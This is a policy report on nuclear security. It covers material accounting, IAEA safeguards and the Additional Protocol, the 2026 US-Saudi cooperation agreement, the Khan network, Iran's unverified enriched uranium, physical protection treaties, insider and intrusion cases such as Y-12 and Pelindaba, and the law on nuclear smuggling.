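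An invented plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480. At the end of the year its staff find 1,018 kilograms:

**1,000 + 500 − 480 − 1,018 = 2 kilograms unaccounted for**

Whether a gap of 2 kilograms is worrying depends on how precisely the plant can measure. If the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, they would throw the balance off by less than 3 kilograms in about two years out of three. A plant that had lost no uranium would then show an apparent loss or gain of at least 2 kilograms about half the time.

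An innocent explanation for the gap does not rule out theft. If an employee had taken 5 kilograms and the errors happened to run 3 kilograms the other way, the accounts would show the same gap. On these figures, a true loss of nearly 8 kilograms would still be within the usual 95% margin. A gap smaller than the measurement error therefore cannot establish whether material has been taken, and neither can a balance of exactly zero.

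Repeated gaps are harder to attribute to chance than a single gap. If the plant's monthly balance came up 2 kilograms short twelve times in a row, the total shortfall would be 24 kilograms. Random errors partly cancel out, so their standard deviation over the year would be only about 10 kilograms. Chance alone would produce a total that far from zero about one year in fifty. A scale that always read slightly wrong could also produce such a shortfall, so an investigator would test the equipment before accusing the staff.

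The problem is worse at large plants, where an error of a fraction of one per cent can amount to more than a significant quantity, so inspectors do not rely on the material balance alone. In the 1960s, a fuel plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of HEU. Some had been lost in waste and in the building itself, and some investigators suspected that the rest had gone to Israel. Decades of inquiries have not publicly established what happened to it.

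### The Additional Protocol

Even perfect accounts cover only material that a government has declared. Iraq and North Korea both pursued weapons while under safeguards, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to make hidden nuclear work easier to find. Governments adopt it voluntarily, and the Arms Control Association counts 144 states, plus Euratom, that have ratified a protocol based on it.

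Ordinary safeguards concentrate on places that hold nuclear material. Under the Additional Protocol, a government must also declare sites such as uranium mines, research laboratories and centrifuge workshops. Inspectors can visit at short notice, go to undeclared places to resolve a question, and take samples from the surroundings, where traces of uranium can reveal past work.

South Korea's protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, while preparing its wider declarations under the protocol, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. They had made about a fifth of a gram, some of it enriched to as much as 77%. The quantity was trivial, but ordinary inspections had missed the experiment.

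Safeguards can also help reveal a theft by terrorists, and an employee who knows that someone will check the stock has more reason to hesitate. But inspectors do not guard the material and may not return for months, and the places they visit most are not necessarily those where theft would be easiest. The protocol's greater reach does little to change this, because a stolen container is no longer at a site that a government could declare.

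### Should buyers be allowed to enrich?

The suppliers' guidelines are much stricter about enrichment plants than about fuel, because the buyer of a plant can keep making enriched uranium rather than receiving a fixed quantity. The recipient must be an NPT member in good standing, have effective export controls, and agree not to use the plant to enrich above 20%. Suppliers should avoid sharing the design and manufacturing knowledge that would let the buyer build a copy. This is the idea behind a "black box" plant, which the host country would have on its territory without learning how the machines work. Since 2011 the recipient has also needed an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", another suitable arrangement with the IAEA.

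The strictest American agreement is the one signed with the United Arab Emirates in 2009. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* explains, the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing and adopted an Additional Protocol. American officials and legislators came to call this the "gold standard". The new agreement with Saudi Arabia departs from it on both points.

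| | UAE (2009) | South Korea (2015) | Saudi Arabia (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Given up | Below 20%, if both governments agree | 5% at first, possibly up to 20% later, if both governments agree |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Already in force | Not required |

The U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. The two countries will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If they agree in writing after that, uranium covered by the agreement may be enriched there to 5%. A further study could lead to enrichment to 20%. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a cooperation agreement. One option is a plant that Americans would build and run. Davenport cites a *Wall Street Journal*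 report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the two-year study concludes against it.

In place of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA would apply special safeguards to sites where the two countries work together. Inspectors could visit these sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. This is better than ordinary safeguards at those sites, but it does not appear to give inspectors a right to visit undeclared places elsewhere in the kingdom, where a government would be most likely to hide a weapons programme. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, quoted in the Altoona Mirror (2026), called the agreement "a revolutionary new approach" to non-proliferation, but he was not praising its safeguards.

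Saudi leaders have repeatedly threatened to match any Iranian bomb, though there is no evidence that the country has broken its NPT obligations. In its assessment for Congress, the administration calls the threats "concerning" but gives more weight to Saudi statements in favour of the treaty. It also acknowledges that the kingdom lacks comprehensive export controls, which it would need before a transfer of enrichment technology could meet the suppliers' guidelines. The missing protocol is a harder problem. Washington might argue that the special safeguards are a suitable arrangement in the meantime, but the word "pending" implies that a protocol is on its way, and Saudi Arabia has not promised one.

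Supporters of the US-Saudi nuclear agreement cite its commercial value. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a partnership lasting decades and worth many billions of dollars. Supporters also argue that if the United States refuses, Russia or China will supply the technology with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts this because neither country has done so despite already working with Saudi Arabia, and because Russia likes to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, which a Saudi enrichment plant would undercut. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) favours approval with measures to limit the dangers.

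The strategic argument would be stronger if the agreement let inspectors go anywhere in Saudi Arabia. American engineers at one plant could learn a good deal about it and might make misuse awkward for the Saudi government, but they would be poorly placed to find a second plant.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to oppose the agreement. The agreement is due to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026). Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* that the resolution's Democratic sponsors intend to return to the issue when their party takes control of Congress. They will have time, since any enrichment must wait for the two-year study. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI, a Washington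 institute that studies the Gulf states, expects the new Congress to be able to hamper the agreement through legislation, oversight and budgets. President Trump has added another obstacle by insisting that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel first, although the agreement does not require this.

The UAE's agreement with the United States lets it ask for new terms if Washington gives another Middle Eastern country more generous ones. A 2026 editorial in The Korea Times, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights*, complained that Washington was offering Saudi Arabia what it had long withheld from South Korea, an ally.

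South Korea has a better case in several respects, since it has a large fleet of reactors to fuel and has accepted the Additional Protocol. But opinion polls there regularly find majorities in favour of the country having its own nuclear weapons. A joint statement in November 2025 promised American support for a path to civilian enrichment and reprocessing, and formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026, according to Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*. Ji (2026), in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reports that the talks have effectively stalled since that first meeting. Enrichment rights have in effect become part of a trade negotiation, because the joint statement also covered $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, and South Korea's presidential security office says that delays to the investment have held up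 the security talks.

A plant that enriches uranium to only 5% would add little that terrorists could steal and use. The greater risk would come later, if the host country raised the enrichment level or lost control of the plant. The Arms Control Association points out that nobody has explained how the United States would protect a Saudi plant in a regional war or if relations with Riyadh broke down.

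### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and ran the programme that enriched uranium for the country's weapons. From the 1980s until 2003 he and his associates also sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan's network bought materials, machine tools and parts separately, because any supplier would have recognised an order for a whole centrifuge plant. The sellers were firms in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and the orders often went through trading companies in Dubai. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of precision parts for a Dubai customer. In October 2003 American and British intelligence services had a ship on its way to Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found those parts on board.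 Malaysian police concluded that the company had not known what the parts were for and had broken no Malaysian law. Courts in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa convicted other suppliers but gave mostly light sentences. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

Each safeguard against such sales had a gap where the network operated. Article III.2 of the NPT already obliged Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates to control exports of enrichment equipment, but neither belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group or had a suitable law. Some of the goods could pass for ordinary industrial parts, and buyers lied about their destination. IAEA inspectors in Iran and Libya were checking declared material, which showed little trace of the secret work. Intelligence agencies uncovered the Libyan trade with help from people inside the network.

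The suppliers had known about part of this problem since the discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret programme, which relied heavily on ordinary industrial goods. They responded with a separate set of guidelines, the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, for items that have both nuclear and other uses. Under these guidelines, governments should consider the buyer as well as the item, including whether the buyer has a history of secret or illegal purchases. The guidelines help only in countries that apply them. After the Khan affair, the UN Security Council required every state to have export controls, and Malaysia passed a comprehensive law in 2010.

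Export controls appear to have had some effect. Khan's network operated for some two decades with the resources and protection he had as the head of a state programme, yet Libya never got a working enrichment plant. Controls that fail to stop a determined government may still delay it by years. All the network's known customers for enrichment technology were governments. Any benefit to terrorists would be indirect, through the extra stocks of enriched uranium that new producers create.

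### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran is one of those customers, and it now has the largest stock of HEU that inspectors have lost sight of. The IAEA last estimated it as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites: 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it is at 60%, the sum is:

**440.9 kilograms × 0.60 ≈ 265 kilograms of uranium-235**

**265 ÷ 25 = 10.6 significant quantities**

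That is not a count of bombs, and the uranium is still short of weapon grade, though most of the enrichment work is done.

Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the uranium is now. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) describes the agency's 1 September 2026 report that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location. Inspectors have an estimated opening stock for the balance equation but no closing stock, so they cannot calculate a gap. The agency aims to detect a diversion of HEU within a month, but it has not checked this stock for almost eighteen months.

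Iran has still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, the IAEA reported in November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have also never seen a further enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material". The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded on 19 November that Iran restore access, Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

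Bombing damaged the plants but also ended the inspections that had tracked the enriched uranium they produced. If inspectors were still verifying the stock, governments would at least know whether it was intact. Those who favoured the attacks can reply that good accounts would not have stopped Iran from enriching further, and that destroying its main plants made this much harder. The attacks reduced Iran's capacity to make more HEU but left other governments less certain about the HEU it already had.

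Most public discussion has been about whether Iran's government might use the uranium in a weapon. Specialists have given much less attention to whether someone else might obtain it. There is no public evidence that any has gone missing, but the National Academies' concern about war and instability now applies to Iran. If officials moved the uranium in a hurry, or if the government lost records and experienced staff, even its own count could be unreliable.

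There are also reasons to think theft is unlikely. The uranium is among Iran's most valuable bargaining assets, so its leaders have a strong incentive to guard it closely, and some of it may lie under rubble that would hinder thieves as well as inspectors. But outsiders cannot verify any of this. If a few kilograms disappeared, the IAEA would probably not find out until Iran reported the loss, someone intercepted the material, or inspectors regained access. By then there might be no reliable record to compare the stock with.

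## Guarding the material against theft

Each state, including Iran, protects the uranium it holds from theft with guards, barriers, access rules and staff vetting, which are together known as physical protection.

A sensor or guard has to detect an intruder early, and the walls and locks then have to delay the intruder until armed responders arrive. Even a vault with very thick walls is of limited use if nobody responds to the alarm.

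Governments usually leave most of the guarding to the company that holds the licence, but they differ over who carries weapons. The plants that the NRC licenses to hold HEU employ armed private guards. Britain has a specialist armed police force for its civil nuclear sites. In Japan the private guards are unarmed, and armed police stand by.

### The Convention and its Amendment

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980 and took effect in 1987. Its protection standards covered only material for peaceful use in international transport. A shipment of HEU fuel had to travel under escort, but the Convention set no rules for guarding the same fuel once it reached the reactor's store. As NTI explains, the negotiating governments considered domestic security their own business. They did agree to make the theft of nuclear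 material a crime and to help one another recover stolen material.

After the attacks of September 2001 that position became harder to defend, and in July 2005 the members adopted an Amendment. It extends the duty of protection to peaceful material in domestic use, storage and transport, and requires members to protect nuclear sites against sabotage. The text, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), obliges each member to have a law on physical protection and an authority to enforce it. Members must also apply twelve principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Under these principles, for example, licence holders should bear the main responsibility and a thief should have to get through several layers of protection, but the number of guards and the strength of walls are not specified.

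Under one principle, the security regulator should be effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The American plan to leave pilot fuel lines to the Energy Department does not fit this principle well.

The Amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the Convention's members and took effect on 8 May 2016. The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* counts 165 parties to the Convention, of which 138 have also joined the Amendment. The Convention does not require the other 27 to guard material that stays within their borders. Iran and North Korea have joined neither the Convention nor the Amendment.

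A larger gap is that the amended Convention does not apply to material "used or retained for military purposes", which makes up some 96% of the world's HEU. The preamble records an understanding that military material receives "stringent physical protection", but no government has to demonstrate this to the others. The Convention also leaves the conduct of armed forces in wartime to other law, so it did not apply to the bombing of Iran's plants.

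UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, covers military as well as civilian material. NTI's *Nuclear Security Primer* (2015) describes it as the only universal and legally binding requirement for physical security. The resolution requires measures that are "appropriate" and "effective", and each government decides what those words mean.

### Stricter protection for more attractive material

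Guarding every gram of uranium like a warhead would be absurdly expensive. The IAEA therefore recommends a "graded approach", in which protection becomes stricter as material becomes more useful to a bomb-maker. Its recommendations, usually known by the document number INFCIRC/225, date from the 1970s. The current version is from 2011, and IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) describes early meetings on a revision. Both the recommendations and the Convention sort fresh material, meaning material that has not been in a reactor, into three categories much like the NRC's:

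| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in HEU | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

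The Convention sets requirements for each category of material in storage during an international shipment. Category III material must be in an area with controlled access. Category II adds constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I, only people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked may enter, and the guards must be in close contact with a response force. The IAEA's recommendations for permanent stores are more detailed but follow the same pattern.

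Category I for HEU begins at a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantity, which leaves a margin in case a group combines material from several thefts. Ordinary reactor fuel never rises above Category III, whatever the quantity. Power stations still have fences and armed guards, mainly to stop saboteurs from releasing radiation.

A government may lower used fuel by one protection category while the fuel emits more than one gray of radiation an hour at a distance of one metre, enough to kill a person who stayed there for several hours. The radiation makes the fuel hard to carry away, though a thief prepared to die might accept the dose. Because the radiation fades, old fuel from a research reactor may need more guarding than it did when it left the core.

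The categories are also crude because they depend on the kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium and don't account for how much work a thief would need to do before using the material. The US Energy Department grades its own material on a finer scale that accounts for this. A finer scale can save money on guards, but it also gives operators a reason to argue that their material belongs in a lower grade.

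### The attacker a site must be able to defeat

Many governments decide how strong protection should be by writing a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. It covers their numbers, weapons and skills, and whether they have help from inside. Officials base it on intelligence, the operator designs defences to match, and mock attackers test those defences. The details are secret. The government is responsible for defending against anything stronger, such as a foreign army.

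The type of attacker that a site must be able to repel greatly affects the cost of security, so companies take an interest in how it is chosen. In the United States, the NRC considers what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. GAO reported in 2006 that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the threat that power stations must defend against after the industry objected. The NRC said that its staff had used their own judgement. GAO objected that the process made the industry's view of what was affordable appear to have shaped an assessment of what terrorists could do.

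Differences in protection between countries matter because a group looking for HEU can choose where to steal it, and a bomb made from it could be used in another country. Under the amended Convention, each state bases its protection on its own "current evaluation of the threat", so a peaceful country may sensibly conclude that it faces little danger and hire fewer guards. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, has argued for years for a common minimum standard that would require every site with weapons-usable material to withstand a capable group of outsiders, a well-placed insider, or both working together.

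The security case for heavily guarding even small amounts of highly enriched uranium is hard to dispute. A country with a few kilograms at one university reactor might say it can't justify a large guard force there, but that is a good reason to get rid of the material.

### The insider

Insiders know the routines, can wait for a good moment, and may be in charge of the alarms, so a site that defeats every mock attack from outside could still lose material to its own staff.

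In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute in Podolsk, took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium over several months. The institute's accounts did not reveal the loss. Police caught him by chance, when he was with neighbours who had stolen some batteries.

Sites respond by checking people's backgrounds, limiting who can enter a store, requiring two people to be present, and scanning everyone on the way out. Precise accounts of the material also help, as the Podolsk case suggests. None of these measures is enough alone. Vetting, for example, looks mostly at a person's past, but someone may become an extremist, run into debt or face threats after being hired.

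Others apply for the job with bad intentions. Roecker's *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, a paper for NTI, describes Ethan Melzer, an American soldier who joined the army to advance the aims of a violent extremist group. In 2020 he gave the group secret details of a base in Turkey where his unit was about to go, so that others could attack it. A court sentenced him to 45 years in prison. The base was reportedly Incirlik, where the United States keeps nuclear weapons, but the plot was to kill soldiers and there is no sign that he tried to reach a weapon.

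Insiders can also cause damage without taking anything. In August 2014 someone deliberately wrecked the turbine of a reactor at Doel in Belgium. The sabotage, in the non-nuclear part of the power station, released no radiation but shut the reactor for months. Only people with authorised access could have got in, but investigators have never publicly identified the culprit.

### Y-12 and Pelindaba

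Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists got through the fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. One of them, Megan Rice, was an 82-year-old nun. They reached the outside wall of the main American storehouse for HEU, a $549 million building that had opened two years earlier. They painted slogans, splashed human blood on the wall and struck it with hammers before a guard confronted them.

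They did not enter the building or get near the uranium, and they weren't trying to. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence of whether the walls would have held against an armed group with explosives, but it exposed problems with the site's response. The Energy Department's inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude" in handling the alarms, and found that the site had let security equipment go unrepaired and that staff had come to tolerate false alarms. Later that year, the inspector general reported that guards had received advance copies of a security test, with the answers.

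The department suspended nuclear work at the site, dismissed the guard company, and put the guards under the contractor that ran the rest of Y-12. Several managers lost their posts. The repairs that followed could probably have been made before the break-in if anyone senior had treated the backlog as urgent.

On the night of 7 November 2007, four gunmen got into Pelindaba, a site near Pretoria that stores HEU left over from the weapons South Africa built and then dismantled. They reached an emergency control centre, where they shot and wounded an employee, and were on the site for about 45 minutes. A second group exchanged fire with guards elsewhere on the perimeter and fled.

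None of them reached the uranium. The government treated the affair as a burglary, and IAEA experts who visited in January 2008 found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been under threat. Some foreign specialists doubted that ordinary burglars would have been so well prepared. Nobody has been convicted, so the motive remains unknown. The state company that runs Pelindaba suspended several security staff and strengthened the site's defences.

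The Convention did not specify how the uranium at either place should be guarded, because Y-12 was military and the Amendment that would cover storage at Pelindaba was not yet in force. South Africa accepted the Amendment only in February 2024, more than sixteen years after the attack.

### Who checks the guards

No organization inspects nuclear security worldwide. IAEA safeguards inspectors have no authority over guards, and the Convention has no inspection system. Members are supposed to tell the IAEA about their nuclear security laws, but many report little, according to NTI's primer. Many members, including Russia, China, France, Israel and Pakistan, have also opted out of the Convention's procedure for settling disputes.

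The closest thing to an outside check is a peer review. A government can invite a team of foreign experts, organised by the IAEA, to compare its laws and selected sites with the agency's recommendations. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) counts 108 of these missions between 1995 and the end of 2024. The host chooses which sites to show, decides whether to follow the advice and usually keeps the findings confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of weaknesses would help a thief, but confidentiality also means a neighbouring country cannot easily tell whether the host fixed anything.

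Countries that supply nuclear material have some leverage over how their customers protect it. The United States sends officials to see how foreign buyers guard American material. GAO reported in 2011 that American teams had made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 and found that the sites met the IAEA's recommendations only about half the time. US agreements with these buyers generally gave no specific right of access, so the visits depended on the host's cooperation. The figures are old, and security improved a good deal after 2010, but they are still some of the best public evidence of how far protection can fall short of what countries promise.

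### What NTI's index measures

Outsiders who want to compare countries mostly rely on NTI's Nuclear Security Index, published periodically since 2012. The index ranks 22 countries that have at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium, scoring each out of 100 on conditions that affect the risk of theft. The scores cover how much material a country has, its security rules, its international commitments and its political stability. NTI (2023) also ranks countries on how well they protect nuclear sites against sabotage, and scores those with little or no weapons-usable material on their support for global efforts.

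The 2023 edition of the index found that conditions were getting worse in the countries with the most material to protect, for the first time since the index began. According to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* (2023), political instability, crime and similar risks had worsened in 12 of the 22 countries, compared with 5 in the previous edition. Eleven countries were doing less to reassure others that their material was secure. Growing stocks of separated plutonium also lowered the scores. NTI's *Nuclear Security Conditions Are Regressing in Dozens of Countries* adds that there had been little progress in guarding against insiders since 2020.

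This worrying list does not show that guards or fences at HEU stores had deteriorated, because plutonium stocks and political unrest can change a country's score even when its security stays the same. Part of the fall in reassurance may also have been temporary. NTI's *Revitalize Nuclear Security Confidence Building* notes that the pandemic stopped the IAEA's peer reviews in 2020, and that only Finland hosted one in 2022. By 2024 the annual number had returned to its earlier peak of six.

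A deeper limit of the index, which NTI can do little about, is that its researchers can read a law that requires background checks but can't watch a guard respond to an alarm. In July 2012, American rules already required guards, sensors and regular tests, but reading them would not have revealed the unrepaired equipment at Y-12. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a country has no rule on insiders, its sites may well be poorly protected against them, but a good rule may not have changed what people do.

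### The summits and the years since

For six years, presidents and prime ministers gave nuclear security their attention. In 2009 President Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, and in April 2010 he invited leaders and delegations from 47 countries to a summit in Washington. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

The summits worked rather well. Leaders were expected to arrive with something to announce, which gave officials at home a deadline. Countries promised to remove HEU, open training centres or ratify treaties, and reported on their promises at the next meeting. The effect is visible in when countries joined the Amendment. NTI's treaty record shows that six ratified it between 30 March and 1 April 2016, around the time of the last summit, and a week later enough countries had joined for it to take effect.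 The leaders in Seoul had wanted it in effect by 2014, so even with their support it was two years late.

At The Hague, 35 countries went further and pledged to meet the intent of the IAEA's recommendations and accept peer reviews. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were not among them, although China and India joined later.

The summits did least about the largest stocks, which were military. They concentrated on civilian material and left military HEU to the countries that owned it. Russia, the largest holder, ended most joint security work with the United States at the end of 2014 and did not attend the last summit. The leaders then passed their unfinished work to the IAEA, the UN and three other bodies, none of which could summon heads of government. One of these, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia co-chaired, stopped meeting after Russia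 invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Roecker believes attention to nuclear security is at its lowest point in decades. Participation at the technical level is more encouraging. NTI's *What the data shows* lists 13 countries that, since the 2023 index, have joined the committee that oversees the IAEA's security guidance, bringing its membership to 52. But senior leaders no longer press for progress or set deadlines.

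Funding has fluctuated too. The IAEA pays for most of its security work from voluntary donations. By its own figures, the amount available for new work was €28 million in 2019, €94 million in 2020, €20 million in 2022 and €28 million in 2024. After inflation, €28 million bought less in 2024 than in 2019. The conditions attached to donations also leave some projects without funds while there is money in reserve for others. In March 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) told the IAEA's board that parts of the programme still had "a significant funding shortfall". Independent groups are short of money as well, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026).

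The United States has long been the main source of money and pressure for better security, but staffing has been disrupted at the agency that runs its own weapons sites. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of the agency's staff, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. That October the agency sent about 1,400 people home without pay during a government shutdown. The guards work for contractors and stayed at their posts, so the sites were not left unguarded. But those sent home included many of the people who oversee the contractors, and weak oversight contributed to the security failure at Y-12.

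The next chance to raise the subject internationally is in April 2027, when members of the amended Convention meet in Vienna to review it. Their only previous review conference was in 2022. They could agree to share more information about their rules, or to make peer reviews a normal expectation, without changing the treaty. Bringing military HEU under the treaty would require another amendment, and the last one took almost eleven years to come into force.

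## Criminal law and the policing of nuclear smuggling

Police, customs officers and prosecutors are responsible for recovering stolen enriched uranium. They may be working far from the theft, because the seller can cross a border and the buyer may come from a third country. Police can normally arrest people only for acts that are crimes under their own country's law, so smugglers could take refuge in a country without a suitable law.

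International law mostly leaves governments to punish smugglers. It obliges governments to outlaw smuggling, and sometimes to prosecute smugglers or hand them over to a country that will. For nuclear material, these duties come mainly from a UN Security Council resolution and two treaties.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* on 28 April 2004, a few months after the Khan network was exposed. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every member without signature or ratification. Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, and the resolution does not rely on one, as Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540*. It applies to "non-State actors", meaning any person or organisation acting without the lawful authority of a state.

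Every state must have and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use nuclear weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. Governments may not help non-state actors obtain these weapons.

The resolution is looser about material. It leaves each government to decide which controls are "appropriate" and lets governments punish breaches of their export rules with either criminal or civil penalties. Someone caught with stolen HEU but no proven plan for a bomb could therefore face a long prison sentence in one country and a much lighter penalty in another, and both governments could claim to have complied.

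Some governments objected that the Security Council, with fifteen members, five of them with vetoes and nuclear weapons, was making law for everyone else. Chatham House, a London research institute, concluded that states must treat such a resolution as valid unless the International Court of Justice rules otherwise. The alternative was a treaty, which would have taken years and left out any country that chose not to join.

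The resolution binds every state, but it has been less effective at making them all act. Governments were supposed to report on their laws within six months. By the United Nations' count, 185 have submitted a first report and eight never have. The resolution sets no penalty for states that fail to act. The Council promised to monitor progress and take further decisions if necessary, but it has not imposed sanctions on any government merely for having weak laws.

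Monitoring is also thin. A committee of the Council reviews the reports with help from a group of experts, which had filled only six of its nine posts in March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026). The Council had not yet chosen the committee's chair for the year, so the United States gave the annual briefing as Council president that month, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Britain complained in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* that "unwarranted objections" were keeping the experts away from meetings with governments. Those meetings matter because many countries that do little are held back more by a shortage of lawyers and trained customs officers than by unwillingness. The committee did publish its first guide to national export controls, and a full review of the resolution is due in 2027.

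### The duty to prosecute or extradite

Two treaties set out what a country must do with a foreign smuggler it finds on its territory, which Resolution 1540 does not cover. The first is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which has criminal provisions as well as rules about guards. The second is the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2005 and which took effect in July 2007. More than 120 states have joined the second treaty, though Iran and North Korea have not.

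When police in a member country find someone whom another member accuses of one of these crimes, their country must either extradite the suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors without undue delay. It may not release the suspect on the grounds that the crime happened elsewhere. Its prosecutors can still decide that the evidence is too weak, so the duty guarantees only that they will consider the case seriously. The treaty can also serve as the legal basis for extradition between countries that have no extradition agreement.

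| | Resolution 1540 | Nuclear terrorism convention | Physical protection convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every state | More than 120 members | 165 parties, of which 138 have joined the Amendment |
| Material covered | Civilian and military | Any radioactive material, civilian or military | Nuclear material for peaceful use |
| Main acts to outlaw | Making, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon | Possessing material or a device with intent to kill, injure or do major damage; using it; threats | Theft, fraud, dangerous handling and threats; under the Amendment, also smuggling and sabotage |
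| Prosecute or extradite | No such duty | Yes | Yes |
| If a state does little | The Council may take further decisions | Arbitration, then the International Court of Justice, unless the state has opted out | Arbitration or the same court, with the same exception |

These treaties leave a gap for military material, which makes up most of the world's HEU. If an employee stole some from a military store and took it abroad to sell, caring only about the money and not the buyer's purpose, a country that caught the seller would have no duty under either treaty to prosecute or extradite. The physical protection convention does not cover military material, and the nuclear terrorism convention mostly requires an intent to cause harm or knowledge that someone else has one. The theft would still be a crime in the country where it happened.

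An unwilling government can be held to its duty to prosecute or extradite suspects, but the process is slow. In 2012, the International Court of Justice ruled on a similar duty under the treaty against torture, finding that Senegal had to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016, eleven years after Belgium first requested his extradition.

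### Two American offences

Congress made nuclear smuggling a federal crime in 1982 to carry out the physical protection convention. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials*, usually called section 831, now covers crimes that include stealing nuclear material, getting it by fraud or force, and threatening to hurt people with it. It also bans possessing or handling the material without authority if this causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or major damage. Since 2015 it has also banned moving nuclear material into or out of a country without lawful authority, and for that charge prosecutors need not show that anyone was in danger.

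The law sets no minimum quantity. It covers material "containing any" plutonium or enriched uranium, as well as natural uranium that is no longer in the form of ore. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies, whether the material is a few grams of reactor fuel or enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The maximum for conspiracy is usually 10 years.

Congress widened the law in 1996 in two ways that help the police. It dropped a condition that had limited some cases abroad to material in peaceful use, which closed part of the treaty gap for American prosecutors. It also let prosecutors prove that someone "represented" to the defendant that death or serious damage was likely, instead of having to prove that the defendant knew this. That helps in undercover operations, where the buyer is a police officer and no bomb will be built.

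Section 831 covers crimes committed anywhere by or against Americans. It also covers crimes committed entirely abroad by a foreigner who is later "found in the United States".

A separate section of the U.S. Code, section 2122, forbids anyone to knowingly take part in developing, making, acquiring, possessing or using an atomic weapon, except in the government's own programme. Congress added "participate in the development of" in 2004, so prosecutors can bring charges before a device is finished. The minimum sentence is 25 years. Section 2122 requires a stronger connection to the United States than section 831 does, such as an American offender, an American victim abroad or an effect on American commerce.

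### The case against Takeshi Ebisawa

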